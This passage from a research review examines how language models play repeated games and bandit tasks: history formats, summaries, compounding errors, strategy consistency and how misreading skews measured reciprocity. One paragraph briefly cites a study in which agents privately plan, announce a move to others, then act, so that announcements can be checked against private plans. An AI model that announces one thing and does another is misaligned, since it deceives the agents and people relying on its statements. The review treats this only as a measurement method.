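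Goodyear and colleagues read some of GPT-4o's reasoning to find out why it did so badly when given chat transcripts. It often considered only the latest round. In some cases it correctly expected other drivers to leave a crowded route, then joined them on the other one. This evidence is anecdotal, since it comes from one agent's last round for each kind of record. The experiment also changed two things at once, because a chat transcript includes the model's old replies and spreads the results over dozens of messages. Deleting the replies but keeping the separate messages would show which of the two hurts performance.

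Equilibrium play is not necessarily good behaviour. In the version with the shortcut, drivers who stay off it make the others better off, and drivers given chat transcripts generally earned more than those given tables. An observer unaware of the prompts might call the transcript group public-spirited and the table group selfish, although both were copies of GPT-4o.

### Lists against statistics

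Both records compared in the traffic game are complete. Researchers have used a simpler task, the multi-armed bandit, to test what happens when statistics replace the list of rounds. In each round, the player presses one of several buttons, each of which pays out with a fixed but unknown probability. The player has to try all the buttons often enough to find the best one, and then mostly stay with it.

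The game has no opponent, and the order of past results doesn't matter. The only useful information in the record is how often the player pressed each button and how often that button gave a reward.

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all now old models. In the harder version of the task, one of five buttons paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. The prompt contained either a list of all past rounds or a summary giving the number of presses and average payout for each button. The prompts also differed in other ways, such as whether they included a hint to explore or a request for written reasoning.

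The models usually failed by settling on a button too early. In 5 of 10 runs with the most basic prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of the game. The only combination that avoided this failure without pressing all the buttons about equally often was GPT-4 with statistics, a hint to explore, and a repeated reminder to reason step by step.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues then ran this combination in games of 200 rounds, 40 with the statistics and 40 with the list. In 3% of the games with the statistics and 12% of those with the list, the model never chose the best button in the second half. They conclude that the statistics were essential.

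The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages suggest, because they correspond to one failed run and five failed runs. If the kind of record made no difference, six failures would be split at least this unevenly about one time in five. The median reward was somewhat higher with the list. Statistics alone didn't help either. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues added them to the basic prompt, GPT-4 failed in 6 of 10 runs instead of 5.

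Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLVE*, provide broader evidence from 16 bandit tasks with up to 20 options. They compared each combination of model and method with all the others and counted how often it earned significantly more. These are the resulting win rates:

| Model | List of rounds | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| Gemma 9B | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.7% | 34.8% |
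| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.5% | 60.0% |

Statistics helped the two stronger models most but made Gemma 9B do worse. A classical algorithm that adds a bonus to the average of each rarely tried option reached 90.6%. Even with statistics, Gemini 1.5 Flash learned very little during a game. In the tasks where options either paid out or didn't, it had chosen the best option 9% of the time after 100 rounds and 11% after 1,000. The classical algorithm went from 33% to 65% over the same rounds.

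Training can reverse the advantage that computed statistics have over lists of rounds. Nie and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate the classical algorithm's choices, using either lists or statistics. Its win rate was 65.6% with lists and 28.3% with statistics. So how useful a record is depends on what the model has learned to do with it as well as on its contents.

Nie and colleagues also define when a record contains enough. Let regret be the expected reward a player loses over *T* rounds by not always choosing the best option. A kind of record is sufficient if

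(lowest regret possible with this record)/*T* − (lowest regret possible with the full history)/*T* → 0

as *T* grows. In other words, an ideal player who saw only this record would lose nothing per round in the long run. Counts and averages meet this condition in a bandit. The definition says nothing about real models, which may do better with a short record than with a complete one that they can't use properly.

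### A summary or a fresh start?

Replacing a chat transcript with a summary also removes the model's earlier replies, and this alone may help. In *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), models searched for a hidden optimum with a limited number of queries. The three tasks were to find the highest point of an unknown curve, the most valuable node of a tree, and the settings of true-or-false variables that satisfied the most hidden conditions. Each task contained tempting but mediocre solutions, and the models often got stuck on them.

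For Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, the experimenters also replaced the chat transcript at regular intervals with a "mission hand-off". A program filled in a fixed template that listed every past query and its result and organised this information, for example by pointing out unexplored parts of the curve. In the hand-off, the experimenters told the model that it was a new agent replacing one that had been terminated, and for the curve they also asked whether the previous agent had got stuck.

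In another condition, the model received no hand-off. It made four separate attempts with a quarter of the queries each, and only the best result counted. The table shows average scores over 50 versions of each task, where 1 is the best possible score and the model had 48 queries in total:

| Task | One chat transcript | Hand-off every 12 queries | Four separate attempts | Simple search program |
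|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Tree | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Conditions | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The hand-offs clearly helped, but separate attempts with no memory of earlier ones helped just as much. An ideal searcher could never gain by splitting its queries into separate attempts, because a single long search can make all the same queries. This suggests that Qwen2.5-7B benefited mainly from breaking off its earlier line of search. Alternatively, the hand-off could have drawn the model's attention to unexplored areas, while the separate attempts could have given it more chances to start in a good place. Testing a hand-off that kept the model's old replies would help to distinguish these explanations.

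In a repeated game, removing a model's earlier replies from its context also has a drawback. Seeing them may lead the model to keep using a mistaken view of its opponent, but it also gives the model a reminder of the strategy it planned to follow.

### Small effects in ten-round games

The format of the history had much less effect on newer models playing a shorter game. Ye and colleagues had pairs of identical models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with 30 games for each condition. The models saw the history as a table or as sentences, with or without statistics such as cooperation rates and total payoffs.

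They also varied the form of the persona (the description of the player mentioned in the first section), which told the model to maximise its long-term payoff and look for patterns to exploit. Besides prose and a bullet list, they tried a small table. Here are the largest differences in cooperation rate between any two forms, in percentage points:

| Model | Form of the history | Form of the persona |
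|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2 | 75.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.8 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.0 | 7.7 |

All four persona effects were statistically significant, but only GPT-5.2 showed a significant effect of the history's form. It cooperated 6.2 points less when it read the history as sentences instead of a table. Adding statistics to the table made a difference of only 1.3 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a larger difference, but its games varied too much to tell whether the form mattered.

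Games between two copies of a model can hide an effect, because copies that cooperate from the start never have to react to a defection. Ye and colleagues also had each model play against opponents that always cooperated, always defected, played tit-for-tat or flipped a coin. Against these opponents, adding statistics to the sentences changed Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate by an average of 11.4 points, counting rises and falls alike. In games between two copies, the same addition changed it by 2.3 points.

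The persona results show this even more clearly. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, the difference between writing the persona as prose and as a table was only 1.2 points. Against the four programmed opponents, the average difference was 58.9 points. Someone who tested the model only against copies of itself would have concluded that the two forms were interchangeable.

### Why the results differ

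Ye and colleagues found smaller effects partly because they made smaller changes. All their histories listed every round, even those with added statistics, and none included the model's earlier replies. Their results therefore don't contradict the experiment with the drivers, which mainly compared records with and without old replies.

The length of the game probably matters too. In round 10, a model has only nine earlier rounds to read and can easily count the moves in any layout. By the last round of the traffic game, it had 39 earlier rounds to read, and some bandit games lasted 1,000 rounds.

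The effect of model generation is harder to judge. GPT-5.2 is much newer than GPT-4o and may read every layout well. But in the bandit tasks, the strongest model gained the most from statistics, so a more capable model isn't necessarily less sensitive to how the record is presented. JafariRaviz and colleagues also tested GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. In one version of the tree task, it scored 0.63 with a single chat transcript and 0.94 with four separate attempts, but using four attempts made little difference in the other two tasks. They did not try the hand-off on GPT-5.

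The type of game affects what a player needs from the record of past rounds. A bandit player needs averages over many noisy results, which a program can calculate exactly. A driver needs to predict 17 other drivers who are also trying to predict each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player using tit-for-tat needs only the opponent's last move, which is equally easy to find in a table or a list of sentences.

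None of these studies varied the form of the record, the length of the game and the model together. A study could do so by having one older and one current model play the prisoner's dilemma for 10 and 40 rounds, with the history given as a chat transcript, a table or statistics alone. Each model should play against programmed opponents as well as copies of itself.

### What the counts leave out

Summary statistics are enough in a bandit problem because the buttons never react to the player. Opponents in a repeated game often react, and when they do, the order of the moves matters.

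Suppose a summary states that the opponent cooperated five times and defected five times. The opponent may have alternated throughout, turned hostile halfway, or started out hostile and then reformed. Here is one history of each kind, using the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| Opponent's rule | Opponent's moves | Model's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate, whatever the model does | C D C D C D C D C D | C D C D C D C D D C |
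| Grim trigger | C C C C C D D D D D | C C C C D C D D D D |
| Tit-for-tat, but starting with a defection | D D D D D C C C C C | D D D D C C C C C D |

More detailed statistics wouldn't help. In all three histories, both players cooperated five times and earned 21 points. There were four rounds of mutual cooperation, four of mutual defection, and one in which each player exploited the other. The statistics that Ye and colleagues added to their prompts would have been identical in all three cases. (Their models could still tell such histories apart, because the prompt also listed the rounds.)

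The best reply is not the same, however. If there is a 90% chance of another round after each one, the model can expect these points from round 11 onward:

| Opponent | Always defect | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 31.1 | 15.8 |
| Turned hostile (grim trigger) | 10 | 0 |
| Reformed (tit-for-tat) | 10 | 27 |

Against the reformed opponent, the model gets nothing in round 11, because tit-for-tat punishes its defection in round 10. After that, it earns 3 points in every round. A player who saw only the statistics and gave the three opponents equal odds would expect 17.0 points from always defecting and 14.3 from always cooperating. If it had to choose between these two plans, it would defect, and would score 17 points less than by cooperating whenever the opponent had reformed. In the log, this sensible decision would look like hostility towards a cooperative partner.

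A program can compute better statistics, such as counts of what the opponent did after each of the model's moves. The alternating opponent never cooperated right after the model had cooperated, while the reformed one did so all five times and the grim one four times out of five. These counts identify the alternating opponent, but the other two look nearly the same. To distinguish them, the summary also has to include whether the opponent has ever cooperated again after a defection. Whoever designs the summary therefore has to know in advance which strategies the model might face.

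### Summaries that the model writes itself

A model could avoid this problem by writing its own summary. For example, "The opponent cooperated until I defected in round 5 and has defected ever since" is short and preserves the important order of events. The model could also record which strategy it is following and why, which neither a table nor computed statistics would show.

But if such a summary replaces the transcript, the model can no longer check the summary against it. In the grim-trigger history above, a summary might wrongly state that the opponent defected first. The model would then treat the opponent's punishment as unprovoked, and each new summary based on the old one would repeat the mistake.

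As with misread moves, small error rates add up. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of introducing a lasting error, the chance of at least one after 40 rewrites is 33%. Rewriting only every ten rounds would reduce this to 4%, provided the model condenses ten rounds as reliably as one.

It is unknown whether 1% is realistic. In the bandit studies, programs computed the statistics, and JafariRaviz and colleagues generated their hand-offs from a template, so none of these experiments measured how accurately a model would summarise its own game. Measuring this would be fairly easy, because the program that runs the game already has the true log. After every tenth round, the experimenter could check each claim in the model's summary against that log. Two copies of the model could then continue from the same position, one with the original summary and one with a corrected version. Any consistent difference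 in their play would come from the errors.

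## Keeping to one strategy over many rounds

Suppose two players both follow tit-for-tat, and player A defects by accident in round 4. B retaliates in round 5. By then A is cooperating again, because it copies B's cooperation from round 4. From there on they take turns defecting:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | D (accident) | C | D | C | D |
| B | C | C | D | C | D | C |

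The accident is the only move that breaks either player's rule, yet both players change their action in every later round. A player can also switch from tit-for-tat to always cooperating, and the log won't show it as long as the opponent keeps cooperating. Counting changes of action therefore doesn't show how well a model keeps to a strategy.

### Comparing rounds with the same relevant history

A better test compares rounds in which the part of the history that matters to the decision is the same. For tit-for-tat, this is the opponent's last move. One can sort the rounds by that move and check whether the model responds to it in the same way early and late in the game. Here is an invented example with 100 rounds:

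| | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 51–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent cooperated in the round before | 90% | 20% |
| Model cooperates after cooperation | 95% | 95% |
| Model cooperates after defection | 10% | 10% |
| Model's cooperation rate | 87% | 27% |

The model still responds to each move exactly as it did before, so its cooperation rate falls by about 60 points only because the opponent turned hostile.

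The test can mislead if it sorts rounds by the wrong part of the history. A grim-trigger player cooperates until the opponent first defects, then defects in every later round. This play is perfectly consistent if rounds are sorted by whether the opponent has ever defected, but if they are sorted by the opponent's last move, the player seems to change its strategy after the first defection.

Every log of a single game, however erratic, fits at least one fixed strategy, because a strategy may depend on the full history and no two rounds have the same history. A single game can therefore rule out a particular strategy, such as tit-for-tat, but it can't prove that the model had no fixed strategy.

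Other conditions should also be the same in the early and late rounds being compared. If the prompt states when the game ends, there is a good reason to play differently in the last round. If the prompt shows up to 80 past rounds, it contains four in round 5 and 80 in round 85. This difference may itself affect play, since cooperation often fell with longer history windows in experiments by Liu and colleagues.

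Models are easier to compare when their opponents follow a fixed rule. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses such opponents so that every model faces the same behaviour. However, the opponent's moves are only sure to be the same for every model if it ignores the model's moves, for example by alternating between two options. Tit-for-tat also follows a fixed rule, but it copies the model's previous move, so models that play differently will face different moves.

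Fontana and colleagues compared each model's moves with the moves that known strategies would have produced against the same opponent, which shows which strategy the model resembles most. But a model that follows tit-for-tat exactly for 80 rounds and then abandons it can get the same overall score as one that makes occasional mistakes throughout. Scoring each block of ten or twenty rounds separately would distinguish the two.

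Another approach is to ask agents for their plans in advance. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), each agent first decides privately on an action and a strategy, then announces a move to the other agents, and finally makes its choice. Comparing the final choice with the private plan shows whether the agent kept to it. However, the agent receives the others' announcements before making its final choice, so a change of plan may be a sensible response to them.

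### Chance, adaptation and drift

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, because the software usually picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. A model whose answers vary in this way can still be following a fixed strategy, as long as each move's probability is the same whenever the relevant history is the same.

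Estimating the probability that a model will make a given move takes many runs from the same history. If a model cooperates in 90 of 100 runs with an early history and in 80 of 100 with an equivalent late one, the difference is only about twice its standard error. Researchers can read the probabilities directly from open-weight models.

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, use these probabilities to separate two sources of switching. Let *p*ₜ be the probability that a model chooses action A in round *t*. If it draws its actions independently, the chance that it switches between rounds *t* and *t* + 1 is

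*p*ₜ(1 − *p*ₜ₊₁) + (1 − *p*ₜ)*p*ₜ₊₁ = (*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ)² + [*p*ₜ(1 − *p*ₜ) + *p*ₜ₊₁(1 − *p*ₜ₊₁)]

The first term on the right is the switching due to the change in probability, and the bracket is the switching due to chance. A model that chooses A with probability 0.9 in both rounds switches 18% of the time, all by chance. If the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.1, it switches 82% of the time, with 64 percentage points due to the change and 18 due to chance.

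Lorè and colleagues call the first term "probability drift", but it includes changes that the strategy prescribes. For example, tit-for-tat's probability of cooperating switches between 0 and 1 every round against an opponent who alternates between cooperating and defecting. The formula separates chance from all other sources of variation, so distinguishing justified adaptation from a change of strategy still requires holding the relevant history constant.

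Tirapongprasert and colleagues print in full a game that gives an example of justified adaptation. Against an opponent who always cooperated, their model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected in the remaining 23. The first defection was risky, because an opponent playing tit-for-tat or grim trigger would also have cooperated in those seven rounds. But either strategy would have defected in round 9, and the opponent cooperated, so from then on the model had good evidence that defecting was safe.

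The same model's reversals within a single reasoning trace, described earlier, are harder to justify because the game's history doesn't change during the trace.

### How small error rates add up

Even a model that means to follow one rule can make mistakes in carrying it out. If it plays each round correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of playing *n* rounds without a mistake is *p*ⁿ:

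| Accuracy per round | 10 rounds | 30 rounds | 100 rounds | Even odds of a mistake by round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 4% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 693 |

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, its chance of making no mistakes falls to *s* after ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. A test of single rounds would barely distinguish 99% accuracy from 99.9%, but the more accurate model can play about ten times as many rounds before a mistake becomes more likely than not.

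How much a mistake matters depends on the strategies. If a tit-for-tat player slips against an opponent who ignores the past, it is back on course in the next round. Against another tit-for-tat player, the same slip starts the alternation shown above, which earns each player 2.5 points per round instead of 3. Between two grim-trigger players, it ends cooperation for good. (As the earlier example of misread moves showed, it also matters whether a player rereads the whole record each round.)

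The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that mistakes are independent. Sinha and colleagues tested whether this is true.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

One experiment gave models a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

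The main tests used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect in the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that low.

Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so an old mistake didn't automatically make the new answer wrong.

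With an error-free history, accuracy in turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which suggests that longer prompts reduce accuracy. Accuracy fell further as Sinha and colleagues inserted more errors into the history. They use the term self-conditioning for this tendency of models to make more mistakes after seeing mistakes in their own earlier answers. A likely reason is that models are trained to continue a text plausibly, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

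The larger models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still did worse when it contained errors.

Gemma 3 12B performed better when it was shown fewer past turns. Asking models to check their earlier totals helped less. Gemma models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and Qwen3 models sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

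Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were about as accurate in turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may reward getting the answer right over continuing the text, or that removing old reasoning from later prompts may help. When they inspected the reasoning, they found that the models didn't refer to their earlier answers. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not stop earlier errors from lowering their accuracy.

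Reasoning also greatly increased how many numbers a model could add up in a single turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could add at most six, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, could add over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, which implies about one error per 10,000 steps if errors are independent. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432. These models date from 2025 or earlier. By this measure, adding up the payoffs of a 100-round game should be easy for a current reasoning model.

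### Number of steps or length of the prompt

Models did worse with a shorter history in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026). The study covers nine mostly older models, from Llama 3.2 1B to DeepSeek-V3, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. In three of its four tasks, the model receives a series of instructions and must track account balances, the value of a variable, or a string of letters that it edits step by step.

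Mittal presented the same instructions in three ways and measured how quickly success declined as the number of steps grew. The slope is the change in the log odds of success each time the number of steps doubles:

| Presentation | Slope |
|---|---|
| One instruction per turn, full history | −0.44 |
| One instruction per turn, shortened history plus a carried-over state | −0.69 |
| All instructions in one prompt | −0.40 |

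At these slopes, a model that succeeds in 80% of four-step tasks would succeed in 52% of 32-step tasks with the full history and 34% with the shortened one. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline.

The results with a shortened history show that models can get worse even when the prompt doesn't keep growing. But shortening the history also removed information, so the steeper decline doesn't prove that length is harmless. If the carried-over state had been complete and correct, the model would only have had to carry out the latest instructions, and the total number of steps should hardly have mattered. The steep decline suggests that the state left out information or contained the model's own mistakes, which the model could no longer check against the original instructions.

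The two studies may differ because their tasks require different information. In the running sum, the model needs only the latest total and the new word, so a short window removes old mistakes without losing anything useful. In Mittal's account task, the model may need a balance that last changed many turns ago.

If this explanation is right, shortening the history should do much less harm in the string-editing task than in the other two, because string editing requires only the current string. Mittal's results could test this if they were separated by task, but the published slopes combine all three.

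Other results show how rough the formula *p*ⁿ can be. In Mittal's fourth task, the model follows a hidden chain of links by inspecting one node at a time. Here are the success rates of four models:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |

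Qwen2.5-72B had a success rate of 87% over eight steps but 13% over 16. If its accuracy per step had stayed constant, its success rate over 16 steps would have been 76%. Short tests can therefore make a model seem far more reliable than it is in long ones.

Averages across models can also mislead. Mittal reports a mean reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success over eight steps, although 0.61⁸ is about 2%. Mittal may have calculated each model's success rate over eight steps and then averaged those rates. For example, two models with reliabilities of 0.99 and 0.23 also average 0.61, but their average success rate over eight steps is 46%, almost all of it from the more reliable model.

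Neither study used a strategic game. In the running sum, the history contains the model's own totals, which may be wrong. In most repeated games, the program records the moves, so the record stays correct even if the model misreads it. But the record also includes the model's mistaken moves, and the model may continue that pattern. The risk is probably greater if the prompt also contains the model's earlier explanations.

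A short window of history may keep a tit-for-tat player from copying its own mistakes, but it can leave out the defection that a grim-trigger player is responding to.

### Switching and communication in repeated games

Lorè and colleagues offer more direct evidence from games. They tested four small open-weight models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Granite 3.3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Falcon 3 7B. Pairs of identical models played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or one of three games with the same four payoffs in a different order. The researchers described the games in six ways, such as a business rivalry or a friendship, and didn't tell the models how many rounds they would play.

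In half of the games, the players sent each other a short message before each move. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they have no direct effect on payoffs and are not binding. The experimenters counted how often each player changed its action from one round to the next.

Messages reduced this switching rate from 63.8% to 18.9% on average. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, 71 showed a significant fall and five a significant rise. All five rises occurred when the prompt described the players as friends or colleagues. The table shows the switching rates for the prisoner's dilemma and for Harmony, a game in which action A is always better for both players:

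| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, no messages | Prisoner's dilemma, messages | Harmony, no messages | Harmony, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.2% | 13.1% | 99.8% | 9.3% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 95.2% | 23.6% | 92.7% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.0% | 21.5% | 13.4% | 11.0% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 52.3% | 35.5% | 27.9% | 24.1% |

Chance can't explain the highest switching rates, because a player who chooses each action independently with a fixed probability switches at most half the time on average. Without messages, 91.5% of the Qwen players and 83.2% of the Granite players changed their action after every round.

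Retaliation can't explain the alternating patterns either. In Harmony, most pairs that alternated perfectly switched together, both choosing A and then both choosing B, whereas two tit-for-tat players who make the same move would keep repeating it.

These models were inefficient, but they may still have been consistent. "Do the opposite of what you did last time" is a fixed rule, yet a player who follows it perfectly gets the worst possible score on this measure. Lorè and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the measure as the persistence of actions. They suggest the models may avoid repeating the letter they gave last. Testing this would require presenting the history differently, which they didn't do.

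The messages also changed what the models played, raising the cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma from 59% to 82%. So the lower switching rate doesn't mean that the models kept more closely to their old strategies. To help test whether they did, one could sort the logged rounds by both players' moves in the previous round, then compare the model's responses in the first and second halves of the game.

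To find out how messages work, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and changed only the latest message. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered the expected switching rate by 12.9 points compared with no message. Reduced randomness accounted for 8.7 points of this, and smaller changes in probability accounted for the other 4.2. But a few irrelevant sentences, such as "The sky is blue", also lowered the rate by 7.4 points. More than half of the immediate effect may therefore have little to do with communication.

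When the same irrelevant text appeared as a message from the partner, it raised Qwen's expected switching rate by 8.2 points. The latest real message made almost no difference to Granite's rate, even though messages had greatly reduced its switching over whole games. That reduction must come mostly from earlier messages and the moves that followed them.

*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026), an earlier study of the prisoner's dilemma, used the same four models but a different measure. Lore and Heydari averaged the cooperation rate of all players in each round, drew a smooth curve through the ten averages, and calculated how far the averages typically lay from the curve. Messages reduced this distance in 20 of 24 combinations of model and description, and the reduction was significant in 17 of them. For Qwen in the business version, the distance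 fell from 0.408 to 0.005.

This measure can miss switching by individual players. If every player alternates between cooperation and defection, and half start with each, the average cooperation rate is exactly 50% in every round and the measure shows perfect stability.

The most useful result comes from runs at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely word. Without messages, the distance was 0.5236 for Qwen in five of the six descriptions and for Granite in all six. An average that jumped between 0 and 1 every round would lie about 0.5 from a smooth curve, so the players were probably all switching choices together every round. This agrees with the later study and confirms that random sampling wasn't the only source of instability.

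Both studies leave out larger models and models trained to reason. Their ten-round games are also too short to reveal a slow change in strategy.

### Small errors in newer models

*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) provides evidence on compounding errors in newer models, using a question game. One copy of a model sees between 4 and 1,024 paragraphs from Wikipedia and must identify which one a second copy has been given. It may ask just enough yes-or-no questions to do this if each one halves the possibilities, so it gets two questions for 4 paragraphs and ten for 1,024. The second copy sees only its own paragraph and the question.

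The prompt doesn't list which paragraphs are still possible, so the first copy must work this out from all the earlier answers. One false answer eliminates the right paragraph, and the rules don't allow the model to go back.

Six models from 2026 played 68 games each:

| Model | Games won |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 55 |
| Grok 4.6 | 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 |
| GLM-5.3 | 45 |
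| Claude Opus 5 | 28 |

The differences among the first five are mostly too small to be meaningful. Together, these five won 95% of the games with two questions and 55% of those with ten. Potash describes the decline with the formula *p*ⁿ and a reliability of *p* = 0.928 per question, but the fitted curve starts above 100%, so it isn't really *p*ⁿ. A reliability of about 0.95 fits the formula better:

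| Questions | Games won by the five | 0.928ⁿ | 0.95ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 86% | 90% |
| 4 | 90% | 74% | 81% |
| 6 | 75% | 64% | 74% |
| 8 | 62% | 55% | 66% |
| 10 | 55% | 47% | 60% |

With 20 to 40 games per row, the remaining gaps could be chance. Whether errors are independent is less clear. Potash's abstract reports that the failure rate did not rise from one round to the next, but the results section says that independence was not tested.

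To find out what went wrong, Potash had three of the models judge the questions and answers. Of the 84 games that the five leading models lost, 30 contained a false answer. In 52, every answer was correct but the questions hadn't distinguished the right paragraph from the one the model guessed. In the other two, the model guessed a paragraph that the answers had already ruled out.

So these models' final guesses rarely contradicted the record, even in the largest games, where the prompt was about 126,000 tokens long. The models may have lost track more often before that. A model that misjudges which paragraphs are still possible will ask less useful questions, and such a game would count among the 52.

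Claude Opus 5 lost mainly because it gave false answers. All three judges agreed that 34 of its answers were false, and 32 of those were a wrong "no". For example, it denied that a paragraph was about a woman, although the first sentence described her as an actress. Its estimated accuracy per round was 90.0%, compared with 99.4% for Grok 4.6. At those rates, the chance of giving no false answers over ten rounds is 35% for Claude Opus 5 and 94% for Grok 4.6.

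The result is weak evidence about Anthropic's best models because, as Potash notes, the company's Fable and Mythos models rank above Opus 5. The test also used only one set of paragraphs for each size and at most eight games per model, so an unusually hard set could have affected the results.

Mistakes are easier to correct in most repeated games than in this one. A model that wrongly judges its opponent to be a defector can revise that judgment when the opponent next cooperates, although the model's own defections may keep the opponent from cooperating.

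## How errors distort estimates of a model's disposition

A player responds to the move it thinks its opponent made, but a researcher reading the log sorts those responses by the move the opponent actually made. If the player misreads some moves, the sorted responses reflect both its disposition and its reading errors.

### What misreading does to a measured strategy

Suppose a player bases each move only on the opponent's last move. It cooperates with probability *a* if it remembers that move as cooperation, and with probability *b* if it remembers it as defection. Strict tit-for-tat has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Generous tit-for-tat forgives some defections, so it might have *a* = 1 and *b* = 1/3. The difference *a* − *b* measures how strongly the player reciprocates.

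Now let the player take each move for its opposite with probability ε. After a real cooperation, it acts on *a* with probability 1 − ε and on *b* with probability ε. After a real defection, it acts on *b* with probability 1 − ε and on *a* with probability ε. The log then shows these cooperation rates:

after cooperation: *A* = (1 − ε)*a* + ε*b*

after defection: *B* = (1 − ε)*b* + ε*a*

Subtracting one from the other gives the measured reciprocity:

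*A* − *B* = (1 − 2ε)(*a* − *b*)

With a misreading rate of 10%, the log shows only 80% of the player's true reciprocity:

| Player | True rates after cooperation and defection | Rates in the log | Measured reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict tit-for-tat | 100%, 0% | 90%, 10% | 80 points |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 100%, 33% | 93%, 40% | 53 points |
| Always cooperate | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0 points |

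The strict player appears to forgive 10% of defections and to defect unprovoked 10% of the time only because it misreads some defections as cooperation and some cooperation as defection. These errors don't distort the estimate for a player that always cooperates, because its moves don't depend on the history.

Misreading the opponent's last move pulls a player's rates of cooperation after cooperation and after defection towards each other but leaves their average unchanged. The player's overall cooperation rate therefore stays the same only if the opponent cooperates half the time. The errors make a reciprocating player look less cooperative than it is if the opponent cooperates more often than that, and more cooperative if the opponent cooperates less often.

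The log alone isn't enough to determine how much of this has happened. Rates of 90% and 10% fit a strict tit-for-tat player who misreads one move in ten, a player who reads perfectly and chooses to cooperate 90% and 10% of the time, or one who misreads 5% of moves and has true rates of about 94% and 6%. But we can calculate an upper limit on ε from the log, because *a* can't exceed 1 and *b* can't be negative. For a player who reciprocates at all, ε is at most (1 − *A*)/(2 − *A* − *B*) and at most *B*/(*A* + *B*). Here, both limits are 10%.

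### Missing defections or imagining them

A player may misread one kind of move more often than the other. Let *c* be the probability that it takes a cooperation for a defection, and *d* the probability that it takes a defection for a cooperation. Then

*A* = (1 − *c*)*a* + *cb*

*B* = (1 − *d*)*b* + *da*

*A* − *B* = (1 − *c* − *d*)(*a* − *b*)

Here are two strict tit-for-tat players with opposite error rates:

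| Cooperations misread | Defections misread | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 98% | 20% |
| 20% | 2% | 80% | 2% |

Both have a measured reciprocity of 78 points, but an observer would probably call one loyal and forgiving and the other suspicious and harsh.

Language models may well err mostly in one direction. In Potash's question game, almost all of Claude Opus 5's false answers were "no". That was a different task, but if a model had the same tendency when checking a record for defections, most of its errors would be missed defections.

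Unequal error rates also remove the upper limit on misreading. Any player who cooperates more often after cooperation than after defection could be a strict tit-for-tat player who misreads cooperations at rate *c* = 1 − *A* and defections at rate *d* = *B*. To rule this out, a researcher has to measure the model's errors on cooperations and defections separately, rather than rely on its average accuracy over all moves.

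### Two loyal players who seem to lose trust

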